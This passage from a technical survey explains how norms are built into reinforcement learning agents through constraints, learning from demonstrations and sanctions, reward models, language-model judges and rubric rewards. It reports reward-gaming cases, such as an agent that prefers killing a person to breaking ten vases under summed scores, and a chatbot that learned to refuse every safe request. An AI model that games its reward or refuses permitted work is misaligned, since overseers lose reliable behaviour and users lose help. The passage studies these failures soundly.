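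Both methods with limits did better on all three rules than any of the fixed weights, but neither reached 99% compliance on all three. In a second set of artificial scenes, where the car had to correct its course, it complied with each rule only 81% to 91% of the time under these methods. Setting a limit therefore gives training a target but doesn't guarantee that the car will meet it when driving.

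The standard version of the new method's learning algorithm rescales the combined reward, so raising the multiplier for one rule also changes the effective weight of the others. The new method instead rescales each signal separately before adding them, which raised compliance with the drivable-area rule from 88.7% to 92.8%.

### What a tolerated rate permits

A limit is easier to understand than a penalty because it describes behaviour directly. Changing it also has a fairly predictable effect. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a driving task with a separate limit for each kind of cost. Relaxing only the limit on hazards raised the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89. Relaxing the limit on touching vases barely changed how often the agent touched them, because it rarely did so anyway.

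But a developer who writes "at most 1%" accepts some law-breaking, and the agent may break the law as often as the limit allows. When Girgis and colleagues set limits of 1% for lava and low battery in a small grid world, their method lowered the multipliers until violations rose towards the limits. A fleet of robots that meets 5,000 red lights a day could cross 50 of them unlawfully and still be within a 1% limit. The robots would also commit their violations at the crossings where they gained the most time, which are not necessarily the safest ones.

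Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that a required probability can seem arbitrary, but say that engineers often derive it from the failure rates of components and a wider safety case. This method makes sense for violations caused by faults, but it doesn't justify a rate of deliberate violations. That rate is for whoever is responsible for the norm to decide.

The developer also has to decide what the percentage is measured against. One violation in a ten-step trip is 10% of steps, but if the robot takes 100 steps over the same trip, it is 1%. Contrary-to-duty obligations need particular care. Suppose the robot may enter on red on 1% of trips, and may stop in the road after entering unlawfully on 1% of trips. It could then stop in the road every time it entered unlawfully without exceeding either limit. To make the robot clear the road in 99% of those cases, the developer has to set the second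 limit to 0.01% of trips, and change it whenever the first limit changes.

### When no policy meets every limit

Limits can also conflict. For example, the robot that has to deliver medicine before noon and can't reach the customer without crossing grass breaks at least one of the norms on every trip. Its rates of late delivery and grass crossing therefore add up to at least 100%. If the developer allows each violation on 5% of trips, the limits add up to only 10%, so the robot can't meet both.

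Both multipliers then rise forever. When the lateness multiplier is larger, the robot crosses the grass, and when the grass multiplier is larger, it stays at the depot. With the same step size for both, it delivers the medicine late on about half of its trips. If the developer raises the grass limit to 25%, the robot is late on 40% of trips and crosses the grass on 60%, which is 35 percentage points over each limit. The method splits the excess equally, although the medicine matters far more than the grass. Normalising the multipliers would stop them from growing without bound but wouldn't make the limits compatible.

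The developer may not realise that the limits are at fault. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes infeasibility caused by badly designed constraints from infeasibility caused by an imperfectly trained policy. Either could make a multiplier keep rising. The 99% targets for the driving model, for instance, may have been unattainable, or the training may have fallen short.

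*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) presents an algorithm that can detect conflicting limits in problems with finitely many states and known probabilities. When limits conflict, it finds a policy that comes closest to meeting them and shows in which direction the developer should relax them. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid quickly with almost no risk of hitting an obstacle, which was impossible. The resulting policy chose at random between a route that wasn't safe enough and wandering around a safe area without reaching the destination. This policy was mathematically the closest to meeting the limits, but a developer might prefer either behaviour alone to the mixture.

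Developers can also use a simple form of ranking, deciding beforehand which norms may be relaxed. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) divides rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones and relaxes only the negotiable ones, by the smallest total amount that makes a solution possible. Equally small relaxations can lead to different behaviour, so the developer may still have to specify which negotiable rule to relax first.

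## Learning norms from demonstrations and sanctions

Limits, rankings and rule bases all require a developer to write down each norm. People learn many norms without having them written down, as when a newcomer to a town watches what others do and notices who gets told off. A learning agent can do something similar if it has records of people's behaviour (demonstrations) or can observe their reactions to violations (sanctions). In principle, the developer then doesn't have to write a violation condition or choose a penalty for each norm.

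### Inferring rewards and constraints from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards: it starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A common version writes the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + w_mφ_m(s,a)

Each feature φ measures something the developer has chosen, such as steps on grass, and its weight w is unknown. The algorithm guesses the weights, trains an agent on them, and compares how often each feature occurs in the agent's behaviour and in the demonstrations. If the agent walks on grass more often than the demonstrators do, the algorithm lowers the weight for grass and trains the agent again.

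Inverse constraint learning assumes the task reward is known and infers only the constraints the demonstrators followed while pursuing it. It looks for behaviour that would have earned more reward but never appears in the demonstrations, and treats that behaviour as forbidden.

Suppose the delivery robot learns from couriers who carry parcels past a small park that is all grass. Cutting across takes five steps and is worth 77.4 points, and going round takes nine steps and is worth 63.0. Every courier goes round, but they might be following a norm against walking on grass or a norm against entering parks. The two norms lead to different behaviour at a second park, which has a paved path that crosses it in seven steps, for 69.8 points.

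| Explanation | First park | Second park |
|---|---|---|
| Norm: keep off the grass | goes round | takes the path |
| Norm: keep out of parks | goes round | goes round |
| No norm, but couriers dislike wet shoes | goes round | takes the path |

The demonstrations don't determine the size of the penalty either. Any penalty above 14.4 explains why the couriers go round, so 20 and 2,000 fit equally well. But only 2,000 would still work if the handover reward doubled.

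Demonstrations of other tasks can narrow the possibilities. A dog walker who uses a park's paved path rules out the norm against entering parks. A developer can therefore look for a single norm reward F that explains the behaviour of both couriers and dog walkers when added to each group's task reward. If both groups avoid something, the reason is less likely to be specific to one job, but it could still be a shared preference, such as a dislike of wet shoes, rather than a norm.

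### A learned penalty in Pac-Man

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) used inverse reinforcement learning to teach an agent not to eat ghosts. The demonstrations were 100 games played by another agent, which the researchers had trained with a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost it ate. This second agent made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error.

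The algorithm had to find weights for four events. As a check, the researchers ran it on games played by an agent that pursued only points. The table shows both sets of learned weights, with each set rescaled so that the sizes of its weights add up to the same total as those of the game's own scores.

| Event | Score in the game | Learned from ordinary play | Learned from play that avoids ghosts |
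|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a dot | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Wins | 500 | 122 | 53 |
| Eats a ghost | 200 | 249 | −930 |
| Loses | −500 | −837 | −225 |

In the game, eating a ghost is worth less than half as much as a win, but in the weights learned from ordinary play it is worth twice as much as a win. Noothigattu and colleagues consider these weights almost equivalent to the true ones because they lead to almost the same best policy. The proportions are even further off in the last column, where the penalty for eating a ghost is about 18 times the reward for a win. In the reward used to train the demonstrator, the penalty was at most twice the reward for a win.

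An agent trained on the last column still learned the norm. It ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored an average of 1,269 points, compared with a maximum of about 1,370 without eating ghosts.

People who demonstrate good conduct may not be good at the task, so the researchers trained a second policy on the game's score alone. An orchestrator chose between the two policies at every step. With a moderate setting, it followed the cautious policy whenever a ghost was edible and the score-driven policy the rest of the time, when no violation was possible. An observer can see which policy is in control at each step.

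The orchestrator learned from a mixture of the two rewards, and the user had to choose λ, the learned reward's share. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. This roughly matches the values in the table, which make eating a ghost worth −930λ + 200(1 − λ) points. That total becomes negative once λ passes 0.18, although the orchestrator also takes later rewards into account. The user therefore still had to find a weight that made the norm outweigh the points, as in the civility game.

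### Learning from people who are doing something else

Demonstrations of one particular job are expensive to collect. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed using records of people doing anything at all, such as shopping, jogging or wandering about. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. The developer writes only the task reward, and the program adjusts it by comparing the agent with people in the same state:

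- If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a penalty.
- If people usually take an action and the agent is less likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a bonus.
- In all other cases, the program changes nothing.

The size of the penalty or bonus depends on how much the agent's choices differ from people's.

In one of three tests, a robot had to cross a room of 100 squares to fetch milk. The room held 16 babies, five of them crying. The task reward didn't depend on the babies, and the robot could choose among 48,620 shortest routes. With the adjusted reward, it learned to avoid stepping on quiet babies and to comfort crying ones. It comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because the people reacted only to babies next to them, while the robot could plan a route past several. In the other two tests,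 a car had to avoid injured cats or pick up elderly people stranded in traffic. In both, the adjusted reward improved the car's conduct with little change in the number of collisions.

The developer sets two thresholds and two scales, however many norms there are. This saves a lot of work if unusual behaviour is always wrong, but unusual behaviour is often acceptable. Most people on a street never walk up to a stranger's front door, so the method could penalise the delivery robot for doing its job. Wu and Lin also generated their "human" data with a program that followed ethical rules 95% of the time, so their tests don't show how well the method works with records of real people.

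### One reward for each demonstrator

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) extended these ideas to neural networks and to demonstrators who disagree. It first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator, then learns how to weight them by showing a person pairs of runs and asking which is better. If one run's weighted rewards total 2 and the other's total 1, the method assumes that the person prefers the first with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. Each answer updates how plausible different weights are, and the program chooses pairs whose comparison should be most informative.

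In one test, an agent was placed in a burning room with six lost people. It earned points for time spent at a fire extinguisher and a reward for saving people, which was learned from 50 demonstrations. Answers to comparison questions always favoured saving more people and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 25 answers, the agent saved 5.8 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained with a single reward model, learned from comparisons alone with 1,000 answers, saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps there.

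In a second test, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, and it broke a vase whenever it stepped on one. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided vases. When the agent learned from the two demonstrators' rewards without the delivery reward, Peschl and colleagues always chose the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases, because the weights on the rewards can't be negative, so no mixture of two rewards that both discourage breaking vases can encourage it.

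Adding the delivery reward weakened this protection. The researchers had written that reward by hand without mentioning vases, and the agent broke more vases as the reward's weight increased.

MORAL has one weight for each demonstrator, so the number of weights doesn't grow with the number of norms. But Peschl and colleagues expect that learning a separate reward for every person may be infeasible with large collections of real behaviour. They also found that agents did worse when trained again on a finished reward function. The learned rewards seemed to depend on the situations that came up during learning, which makes them hard to reuse.

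### Norms mixed with preferences

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) object in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that a reward function doesn't distinguish a community's norms from people's personal preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of one another, so it is only a widespread preference. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people both do it and expect it of others. Demonstrations show what people do but not what they demand of one another, so a robot that learns only from demonstrations can't tell whether people are obeying a rule or acting for their own reasons.

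Comparing many demonstrators helps distinguish habits from norms when only a few people have the habit, but a habit as common as putting milk in coffee can still look like a norm.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make a related criticism of the Pac-Man experiment. They argue that because the learned reward mixes points for eating dots and winning with a penalty that is supposed to be moral, it gives no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral or immoral. They prefer designs with a separate reward for each value, because these can represent several distinct reasons for or against an action.

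The mixture also makes it harder for a developer to change one norm. The Pac-Man reward has only four weights, so a developer can read the one for ghosts and change it. But to permit eating only blue ghosts, the developer would need to add a feature for colour and a weight for it. MORAL's rewards are neural networks, and both demonstrators' rewards discourage breaking vases. A developer couldn't drop that norm by changing the weights on those rewards without also removing the incentives to help and clean.

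### Inferring rules instead of rewards

One reply to this objection is to infer the norms as explicit rules that a developer can read, correct or delete. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for temporal logic formulas that explain demonstrations. They score a formula by its violation cost, the smallest number of steps that must be ignored for the formula to be true, with later steps counting less. A good formula has a low violation cost for the demonstrator and a high one for an agent that acts at random.

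Suppose a courier enters the road on red once, while an officer waves them on, and a random agent does so five times on average. Without discounting, three candidate formulas might score as follows.

| Formula | Cost for the courier | Cost for the random agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never enter on red | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Never enter on red unless an officer waves you on | 0 | 4.9 | −4.9 |

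The comparison with random behaviour keeps the method from choosing the empty rule just because nobody can break it. The third formula fits best but is longer than the second. The method scores complexity separately, because otherwise a formula could add an exception for every oddity in the data. Someone still has to decide how much extra length to accept for a better fit.

In a later paper, *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little report that this method and its successors worked only in small domains. One successor could infer how much weight a demonstrator gives each norm when norms conflict.

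Their own method is much simpler. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats all of these as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden and then learns its task using only the obligatory and permitted ones.

The researchers tested this in a simulated supermarket where shoppers had to find the baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent inferred an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 locations where it had to choose. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training and broke no norms. An ordinary agent needed about 1,500 episodes to become reliable and broke norms while learning. Inverse reinforcement learning took about 50 hours on the same task. It recovered the reward for reaching the baskets and the penalty for each step, but nothing useful for learning norms.

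However, most of the 278 "obligations" were just efficient steps towards the baskets. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the method may label an action obligatory merely because it is the best one, or forbidden merely because it is a poor one. The method is safer than a learned reward, but it confuses norms with efficiency even more. It also assumes that actions always have the intended result. If the robot slips into a state that no demonstrator visited, the method forbids every action there.

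The researchers still had to write norms to produce the demonstrations. They trained the demonstrator with a penalty of 50 for each violation, using handwritten detectors to flag violations of the supermarket's norms, such as those against shoplifting and blocking the exit.

### Assigning a probability to each rule

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, assume that everyone in a community follows the same norms while pursuing separate goals. This helps separate norms from preferences, because the learner starts with a model of what each agent wants. The learner raises the probability of a norm when agents don't do something they would otherwise have done.

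Suppose the robot starts out 5% sure that a norm forbids walking on the grass. A passer-by who could save time by crossing goes round with probability 95% if the norm exists and 50% if it doesn't. Each person who goes round multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so the robot is more than 95% sure after ten people do so. Each person who crosses divides the odds by ten, and four more people must go round to offset that.

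Oldenburg and Tan tested this in a simulated orchard beside a river that gradually became polluted. They gave the learner 68 candidate norms, which they generated by combining facts and numerical thresholds. One norm required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. About 3 × 10²⁰ different sets can be formed from the 68 candidates, so the learner updated the probability of each norm separately.

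The learning agent watched three experienced agents that followed five of the norms. Within 300 steps it had learned most of the five, whereas methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error needed millions of steps. It failed to learn that farmers must pay the cleaners, because the farmers had to chase a cleaner to pay and failed so often that the norm seemed not to exist.

The learner also accepted many norms that nobody was following. The table shows the results after 300 steps, counting a norm as accepted once its probability reached 95%. The last column is a rough estimate from the two before it.

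| Norms in force | Share of them accepted | Share of accepted norms that were real | False norms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% | about 9 |
| 2 | 82% | 12% | about 12 |
| 3 | 83% | 18% | about 11 |
| 4 | 83% | 22% | about 12 |
| 5 | 83% | 32% | about 9 |

With five norms in force, more observation reduced the share of accepted norms that were real, from 47% after 75 steps to 32% at the end.

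Some false norms came from coincidences. The cleaners never let the river become more than 55% polluted, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was that dirty and concluded that moving was forbidden at those levels. Others overlapped with real norms. A duty to clean the river at 30% pollution produces behaviour that also fits a duty to clean it at 40%. Because the learner judged each norm separately, finding the real one didn't make it less confident in the others.

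A developer can at least find these mistakes by reading the accepted norms, and can delete the one about moving near a dirty river. Such a mistake would be much harder to find in a neural network. But the developer has to check about 13 rules to find four real ones, and also has to supply the facts and thresholds the program uses to build its list.

### Hidden norms and public sanctions in NormGym

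Sanctions provide the information about people's demands that demonstrations leave out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether agents can use it. NormGym is a set of small simulated places, such as a café and a clothes shop, where a newcomer has to carry out errands among five to nine other agents. Each episode has one hidden norm out of 50. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a language model can't rely on customs it already knows. They fall into four families:

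| Family | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | use only certain exits |
| Procedure | 11 | visit a certain zone before sitting down |
| Coordination | 16 | queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | take seats in a set order |

Agents can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on the offender. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm while it runs its errands. It must then complete new errands without breaking the norm, using what it believed at the end of those steps. The main measure, joint success, is the share of test episodes in which it finishes both of its errands with no violations.

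| Agent | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best deep reinforcement learning agent | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. People reached 88% joint success, counting only the best participant for each of 25 norms.

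The deep reinforcement learning agents trained separately on each norm for a million steps, with a penalty for every sanction. One agent completed all its errands when it trained without penalties for violations and collisions, but only 10.7% of them when it trained with those penalties. This resembles the earlier cases in which penalties kept an agent from learning its task.

The language models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without being sanctioned, but kept this belief until it received a sanction itself. The Bayesian learner in the orchard did learn from watching others, but it accepted too many norms.

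The better models did more than copy what they saw. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm.

Extra training helped only slightly. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions raised joint success from 0% to 13.7%. Training on either skill alone gave at most 2%. Even after training, the model's beliefs barely changed when it watched other agents.

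Norms are also easier to learn in NormGym than in a real community. NormGym has one norm at a time, the norm never changes, and every violation leads to an immediate and correct public sanction. Real people may say nothing about a violation or object to something that breaks no norm.

### How many demonstrations would be enough?

More norms don't necessarily require more demonstrations, because one recording can contain evidence about many norms. In the orchard, the learner found about the same share of the norms whether two or five were in force. But the experiment tested at most five norms, and the learner's false norms came from the list of 68 candidates. A longer list would probably produce more false norms.

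Demonstrations are also weaker evidence of a norm when people have less reason to break it, and even a large number provide almost no evidence if nobody is tempted. If crossing the grass saves so little time that 90% of people would go round even without a norm, each person who goes round multiplies the odds that the norm exists by only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. The robot then needs 109 people instead of ten to become 95% sure.

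Many everyday norms apply in only one setting, so each new setting needs its own demonstrations. Norms for a particular role are even harder to learn, since only people in that role can demonstrate them. In the orchard, Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with new ones to see whether norms would survive. Agents passed on a prohibition that applied to everyone even when they lived for only 50 steps. They didn't reliably pass on duties tied to a role even when they lived for 600 steps, though this was partly because they kept changing which norms they followed.

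Exceptions to a norm can be rarer than any setting in which it applies. If an officer directs traffic at one red light in a thousand, a developer who wants ten examples of this exception has to record about 10,000 red lights. If an ambulance also arrives at one red light in a thousand, independently of the officer, both are present at about one red light in a million. A developer who already knows about the exception can write it in one line instead of recording demonstrations.

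Only people who have broken a norm can demonstrate how to meet a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies after the violation. Careful couriers who never enter the road unlawfully provide no examples of clearing it afterwards. The developer could record less careful couriers, but would then have to label their violations so that the robot didn't learn to commit them.

Sanctions are just as scarce when people rarely break a norm. If one person in a thousand enters on red and bystanders object half the time, the robot has to watch about 2,000 people to see one objection. It can get sanctions faster by breaking norms itself, which is how the models in NormGym learned best. That may be acceptable for a norm about queueing, but not for one against injuring pedestrians.

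## Reward models and language models as judges of norms

A developer can record the robot's behaviour, using a simulator if the behaviour is dangerous, and ask people to judge it rather than wait for bystanders to object to a violation. A model trained on their answers can then score far more behaviour than people have time to watch. A newer option is to describe the norm to a language model in plain words and have it judge the behaviour. Either way, the developer doesn't have to write a test for every norm, but training depends on a judge that makes mistakes.

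### Learning a reward from people's judgments

A common kind of reward model learns from comparisons. People look at two recorded runs, A and B, and choose the better one. The model gives the runs scores r_A and r_B, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. As in MORAL, the usual assumption is that people prefer A with probability e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). The agent then trains on the scores as it would on a handwritten reward. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons reduce the need for complete demonstrations, but that raters can't observe everything and are often inconsistent.

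The developer doesn't write violation conditions or choose penalties, but the size of a learned penalty depends on how much raters agree, which isn't the same as how serious the violation is. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a run in which the robot waits at a red light to an otherwise identical run in which it crosses. The two runs' scores fit these answers when they differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If 95% also prefer a run in which the robot keeps off the grass to one in which it doesn't, those two runs' scores also differ by about 2.9. The model can learn that one violation is worse than the other only if raters also compare the two violations directly.

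The rated examples also have to cover every norm. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots at OpenAI to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. After their first run with human ratings, the chatbot refused every safe request in the test set. The rated examples included too few low-scoring refusals of safe requests, so the reward model hadn't learned to give such refusals low scores. In another experiment, some raters favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. To correct such a mistake, developers often have to relabel old data or collect new data, whereas they can correct a handwritten condition by editing a line.

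### A classifier trained on a children's comic

A classifier trained on other material can replace human ratings of the agent's own behaviour. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used one in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*. Frazier and others had trained it in 2019 on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier takes a sentence describing an action and produces one score for "normative" and another for "non-normative". It was up to 90% accurate on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text.

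The researchers tested three ways of using these scores in small text-based worlds. The first multiplies the task reward by the normative score, and the second multiplies it by the difference between the two scores. The third, policy shaping, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the difference to re-rank the agent's actions at each step.

| World | The agent's choice | Trained on the task alone | Trained with the classifier |
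|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | can help teammates at no cost | doesn't help | about 40% of actions are normative with the first and third methods |
| Superhero | can stop a robbery peacefully, or faster by violence | prefers violence | almost always peaceful with the first two methods, usually with the third |
| Clerk | can help customers, but each time loses the reward for one form | doesn't help | only the third method helps often |

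In the clerk's post office, policy shaping reduced the task score to about 40% of the highest observed. Al Nahian and colleagues think the other methods failed there because the normative reward didn't make up for the lost points. Multiplying the two rewards makes this worse, because an action with no task reward earns nothing, however kind it is.

One classifier served all three worlds, and nobody wrote a norm for any of them. But the agent's behaviour depended on which of three descriptions, written by crowd workers, was used for each action. The superhero strongly preferred normative actions with two sets of descriptions, but with the third the classifier misclassified some actions and the agent mixed good conduct with bad. A developer can't fix this by correcting a rule, because the classifier has no list of rules. The classifier also reflects the manners of one society at the time the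 comics appeared.

### Language models that score behaviour

A language model can judge behaviour against a norm that the developer chooses. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, replaced the reward function with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They gave it a description of the task, the user's description or examples of the desired behaviour, and a text record of what the agent did, then asked whether the agent had behaved as desired. A short program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

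In one test, agents learned to negotiate over books, hats and balls in a particular style, such as "stubborn" or "versatile". GPT-3's prompt contained three examples of each style. On average, the trained agents came within 4% of the accuracy of agents trained on the true reward. A conventional classifier needed hundreds more examples to label negotiations as accurately as GPT-3. Kwon and colleagues also let ten people choose a style and supply the examples. These users rated agents trained in their style 3.72 out of 5 for matching it, and agents trained in the opposite style 1.56.

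Current models understand written norms well. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 90% joint success in NormGym when told the norm. A developer could therefore ask a model whether the robot entered the road unlawfully, but someone would still have to convert the robot's sensor readings into text, which is the same work the labelling function does. Kwon and colleagues wrote a separate converter by hand for each task.

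A yes-or-no answer also doesn't determine a penalty. Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, had GPT-3.5 score events from −10 to 10 and used the scores as rewards in a small grid world. GPT-3.5 gave −3 to breaking a vase and −10 to killing a person. In one map, the agent could reach the exit only by breaking ten vases or killing one person. Breaking ten vases gives a total of −30, so killing the person gives a higher reward.

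Each score seems reasonable by itself, but the scores are added together, and on a scale that ends at −10, no score for killing a person could outweigh even four broken vases. When Wang prompted GPT-3.5 to compare the two outcomes, it chose the broken vases as the better one. Wang therefore had it compare pairs of complete runs during training and slightly raised the estimated value of every action in the chosen run. By the end of the experiment, the agent no longer killed the person. Wang had also set by hand the range of the scores and the reward of 100 for reaching the exit, to make sure the agent still had enough incentive to finish its task.

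### Language models that write the reward

Calling a language model at every training step is slow and expensive. The model can instead write the reward function as code, which then runs without it. Eureka, a 2023 system, made this approach well known. Its language model proposes several reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using training statistics.

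Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, observe that a task reward can be reused, but the effort of designing rewards for people's further wishes "grows linearly with the number of distinct behaviors desired". In their system, GPT-4o writes two reward functions, one for choosing subtasks and one for carrying them out. In a rescue simulation, for example, the agent should deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the next, and avoid hazardous areas while carrying supplies.

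The first of these rules depends on what the agent delivered last. An ordinary reward function of the current state and action can't express that, for the same reason that a deadline needs an automaton. Among agents that completed the task, 69% followed the specifications perfectly with the two-level rewards, compared with 12.5% with ordinary ones. The corresponding shares were 62.5% and 0% in a household simulation, and 93% and 10% in a cooking game.

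GPT-4o also chose the sizes of the rewards. The researchers told it roughly how large the task reward was, so that the new rewards would be neither too small to matter nor large enough to disrupt training. Their automatic filter then discarded rewards that kept the agent from doing its task. It didn't check whether the agent followed the specifications, so a penalty too small to work could pass. Each domain had only one or two specifications, so the results don't show how well a model would balance ten.

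A system can also check a reward by watching the behaviour it produces. A simulated humanoid trained with rewards written by Eureka was supposed to push a package to its destination, but threw it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to analyse videos of the trained agents, describe what had gone wrong and revise the reward code. On four humanoid tasks, GPT-4.1 rated how well the resulting behaviour matched the instructions at 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, although Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often (52% against 42%).

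The reward code that GPT-5 wrote was still a weighted sum with one term for each part of the instruction. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the agent from trying to throw it. A single search for good code on a humanoid task took 40 training runs, with eight candidates in each of five rounds. The developer no longer has to program or tune the reward, but the system still has to search for the weights.

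### Grading a language model against written rules

Language models are often also the agents being trained. An action is then a reply or a call to software, and the norms specify what the model should refuse, disclose or check first.

Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's rules for refusals into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model, the grader, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then ranked combinations of statements. For an unsafe request, a polite refusal ranked above a judgmental one, which ranked above a reply that complied. The total reward was

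R_total = R_model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_model is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. There were 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on whether the chatbot should refuse firmly, refuse gently or comply.

A program fitted the weights to the ranking by trying to make the better reply in every pair score at least 1 point higher, minimising the average shortfall. Suppose R_model gives 1 to a polite refusal, 1.5 to a judgmental refusal and 3 to a reply that complies with the unsafe request. A weight of −1.5 for judgmental language lowers the second reply to 0. The third must then score −1 or less, so the weight for complying has to be −4 or lower. This is the same idea as computing penalties from a ranking of norms, and the weights again depend on the rest of the reward.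 If a new reward model gave 6 to the third reply, the weight for complying would have to be −7 or lower.

Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop and used replies that a language model generated for the purpose. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. The table shows how human evaluators judged the resulting chatbots.

| Training | Replies free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
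|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules and fitted weights | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance but let through some unsafe content that the human ratings had eliminated. They also needed a capable grader. Grading accuracy on the labelled replies rose from 44% with the smallest model tested to 94% with the largest.

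### The weights in a rubric

A more general version of this method uses rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular task or request. A judge marks each item as met or not, and the marks become a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) does this for questions that have no single correct answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_Ns_N) / (sum of the positive weights)

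Each s is 1 if the reply fits the item and 0 if it doesn't. Items that describe bad behaviour have negative weights. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

Suppose the delivery company trains a chat assistant with this rubric:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Checks the customer's identity before giving out an address | 5 |
| States when the parcel will arrive | 3 |
| Apologises for the delay | 2 |
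| Keeps the reply short | 2 |

An assistant that skips the identity check but does everything else scores 7/12, or 0.58. One that only checks the customer's identity scores 5/12, or 0.42. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, because easy items make up for a missed critical one. The identity check outweighs the rest only if its weight is above 7. If the company adds two more items worth 2 points each, that weight has to be above 11. The developer therefore has to reconsider an old weight whenever the list grows, even though the new items have nothing to do with identity.

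Treating negative results as 0 also means that further violations go unpenalized once the total reaches 0 or below. Suppose the company adds two items worth −20 each, for revealing another customer's address and for promising a refund that the company doesn't owe. An otherwise perfect reply with one of these violations scores 12 − 20 = −8, which becomes 0. A reply with both also scores 0. The merchant had the same incentive to fight the bandits when every step with a violation carried one fixed penalty.

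Researchers have tried several remedies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), failing any essential item reduces the reward to zero, so easy items can't compensate for it. But after one essential failure the other items no longer affect the reward, which makes this method unsuitable for contrary-to-duty obligations. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts an item's score when that item depends on others, since a plain sum treats all items as independent. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tests a version in which the judge reads all the items, with labels for their importance, and gives a single overall score. This avoids tuning numerical weights, but the score doesn't show how the judge weighed the items against each other.

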